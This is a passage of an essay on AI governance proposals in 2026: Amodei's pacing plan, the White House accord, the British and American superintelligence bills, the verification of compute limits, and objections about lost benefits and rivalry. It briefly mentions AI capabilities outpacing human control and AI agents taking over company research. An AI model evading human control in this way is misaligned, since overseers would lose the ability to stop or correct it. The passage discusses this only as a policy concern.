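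3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The second needs government support because the law restricts some kinds of coordination. For example, rival companies that agree to delay better products may look like a cartel.

After Mowshowitz and others pressed for concrete steps, Amodei (2026) published an outline of legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the pace of frontier AI development, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that even if a company wants to set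 a good example, racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) makes others race too.

An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, was more specific about when to stop. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause too once they are notified. This removes much of the disadvantage of being honest, because the company that finds the danger doesn't stop alone. But it also gives every company a reason not to look very hard for dangers, so outsiders would have to do the testing.

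The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, requires no slowdown. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external evaluator and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both claim to have complied.

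The same month, the United States took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it would not limit what either country builds, and it would depend on each choosing to report its own failures.

A real limit would be much harder to agree on. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while the United States keeps its controls on exporting chips there, so China would have to accept both a slower race and a worse starting position. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", as Alberto Romero notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Romero also reports that Trump refused to slow down, which meant that neither of the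 two governments that matter most had accepted the basic bargain.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Two sets of bills would go much further than these pledges. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban developing, deploying or operating AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Ministers would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such AI.

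This definition comes close to Pettit's idea of domination, because it covers what an AI system could do to the authorities even if it never does it. But nobody may know whether a system has this ability until the system is built. The restrictions on precursors are meant to solve that problem, but officials would have to decide in advance which chips, data or research are dangerous. The definition also concerns officials, not workers, so it would not prevent obedient AI from replacing most of a country's workforce.

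The American bills, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, and would ban superintelligence altogether. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A count of operations is much easier to apply than a judgement about whether an AI could subvert a government, but it is cruder, since a harmless model can take a lot of computation and a dangerous one might take less.

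| Proposal | What it would limit | Who could punish a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Nothing until lawmakers adopt it | Nobody | A campaign platform |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Nobody | A request to the US government |
| Amodei's plan | Secrecy about safety at first, later the pace of progress | Nobody until a law passes | Anthropic and OpenAI work with outside evaluators; the law is an outline |
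| White House Accord | Poor internal controls, but not the pace | Nobody | Signed and voluntary |
| US–China hotline | Nothing | Nobody | Announced |
| British bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | British authorities | No government support |
| American bills | Large training runs and superintelligence | Federal authorities | In committee |

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for American legislation. But bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and Trump could veto them. He has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Local voters have had more immediate success. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres led to restrictions, although voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on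 infrastructure.

### Britain's position in December 2026

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it would probably get little further, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

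Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a broader plan on 14 September. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he calls for a law covering AI from its development to its use and a single regulator able to enforce it. In *AI & Human Rights* (2026), the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor say the regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they warn that one body covering everything from hospitals to law firms might lack specialist knowledge. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but it does not appear to have published one by early December.

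The UK government's policy is to have existing regulators control most AI at the point of use. A minister restated this policy in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer of 28 September, and pointed to cooperation with other countries on testing. Rules on use can protect a patient or a job applicant, but they do little about a model that causes harm during training.

To address that gap, a Commons committee proposed in November a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training and delay or ban a model's release (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. It wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because they answer to Parliament.

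Burnham then changed the government's tone, but he has not yet changed the law. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The AI Security Institute had advised him that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though this was highly uncertain. In its letter, the institute also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

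Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can detect and stop AI that goes wrong, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The announcement mentions neither Sobel's bill nor a reply to his committee. The guardrails would help against AI that escapes control, but none of them would keep people necessary to the economy or the state. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act.

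### What inspectors could check

Earlier treaties show how much verification matters. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after joining it.

Like missiles, large computing sites are harder to hide than germs. They need big buildings, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a town or even a city, so satellites and grid records can reveal them. Few factories make the most advanced chips, which would help inspectors trace where the chips go.

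Training runs are harder to check, but their scale makes them harder to hide. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take almost 800 years to reach the American bills' limit of 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 such chips would take about 29 days. A developer would struggle to hide that many chips in an office. But someone outside the building couldn't tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need the operating records and a way to check that they were genuine.

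A fixed threshold also weakens over time. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years. A company could then legally build a model with the same ability. Regulators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would affect a larger share of ordinary research.

Outside evaluators could see things that satellites can't, such as whether a company skipped a safety test or let AI agents take over its research. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. But before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses and had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Evaluators at AI companies lack the legal powers those supervisors had. An evaluator may also hesitate to report a company that can dismiss it.

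It would be almost impossible to verify how far officials and managers rely on AI advice. Suppose an AI advises two ministers to close a hospital. One spends a day questioning the figures and talking to doctors before she agrees, while the other signs after reading the first line. In both cases, the official record shows that the AI recommended the closure and the minister approved it. Even if the second minister accepts 98% of the AI's advice, that doesn't prove undue reliance, because the advice may simply be good.

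Planted errors and records of people's own first judgements can reveal such reliance on AI inside an organisation willing to test for it. A rival government would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors run these tests on its cabinet, and even if it did, a minister could still consult a chatbot on her phone. If inspectors detected 2% of breaches, the penalty in the banks' game would have to exceed 50 to deter them. A treaty could therefore limit the building of more capable AI, which would slow the replacement of people, but each country would have to protect its own officials' judgement without knowing whether its rivals were doing the same.

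### Lost benefits

Delay can cause deaths. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, postponing it by one year would result in a million more deaths.

Supporters of limits can answer that the delay may prevent something worse. On those numbers, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a billion-death catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But nobody has measured how much a year's delay would improve safety, which depends on whether companies use the time for research that works.

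Another reply is to slow only the release of new models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI to medicines, which companies keep developing in laboratories but can't sell until they pass safety tests. Slowing only releases would preserve much of the research, but it would not have prevented the breaches of 2026, many of which happened during testing or training. It would also give AI companies' staff exclusive use of their best systems for longer, which would make concentrated control more dangerous.

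A narrower limit could restrict general systems that can do most people's jobs but exempt specialised tools, such as programs that predict how a drug binds to a protein. The loss of medical progress would then depend on how much of that progress needs general AI, which researchers still dispute.

### Rivals who ignore the limits

Trump has made the competitive objection most bluntly. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. He later signed a version of the order. Amodei shares the concern about competition, and argues against a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

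However, a country that is ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead. If it leads by 18 months and slows down enough to lose six, it is still a year ahead. It may lose less than that, because rivals who copy its published methods will also have less to copy. This depends on the leader knowing the size of its lead. If the real lead were only four months, the same slowdown would put it behind.

A large market can also impose its rules on foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to a provider from any country that sells its system there, so a company can't escape it by moving its headquarters. In the banks' game, losing access to customers is a penalty, and could easily be large enough to deter a breach. That penalty has no effect on a foreign army, because an army doesn't need European customers.

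Winning the race may be worth little to a country's citizens if their government wins by handing its decisions to AI and leaves them without a say. But being conquered or coerced by a foreign power would also take away their say, so a government that wants to protect its people's agency can't ignore its rivals. The case for acting alone is strongest for limits that put a country at little disadvantage, such as having a human decide whether to go to war after proper advice and debate, when there is time for it.

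### Protection for the companies already ahead

Limits may also protect the companies that ask for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness but doesn't trust him to set the pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. If every company slowed down then, Anthropic would have longer to profit from its lead.

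A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but it matters who writes the limits. A legislature could set the pace after hearing from smaller companies and the public, and make evaluators answer to a regulator. Companies would keep some influence because they supply much of the information lawmakers rely on, which is another reason to give evaluators a legal right to see it.

The details of a limit can protect newcomers or shut them out. At $2 an hour to rent each chip in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. That is trivial for OpenAI, and a well-funded start-up could also afford it, so the American bills' pause would affect more than a few giants. If companies could keep selling the large models they had already trained, the start-up would be shut out, because the pause would stop it from training a competing one. Lawmakers could avoid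 this by applying the same review to existing models, or by requiring the owners of approved models to license them to competitors on fair terms.
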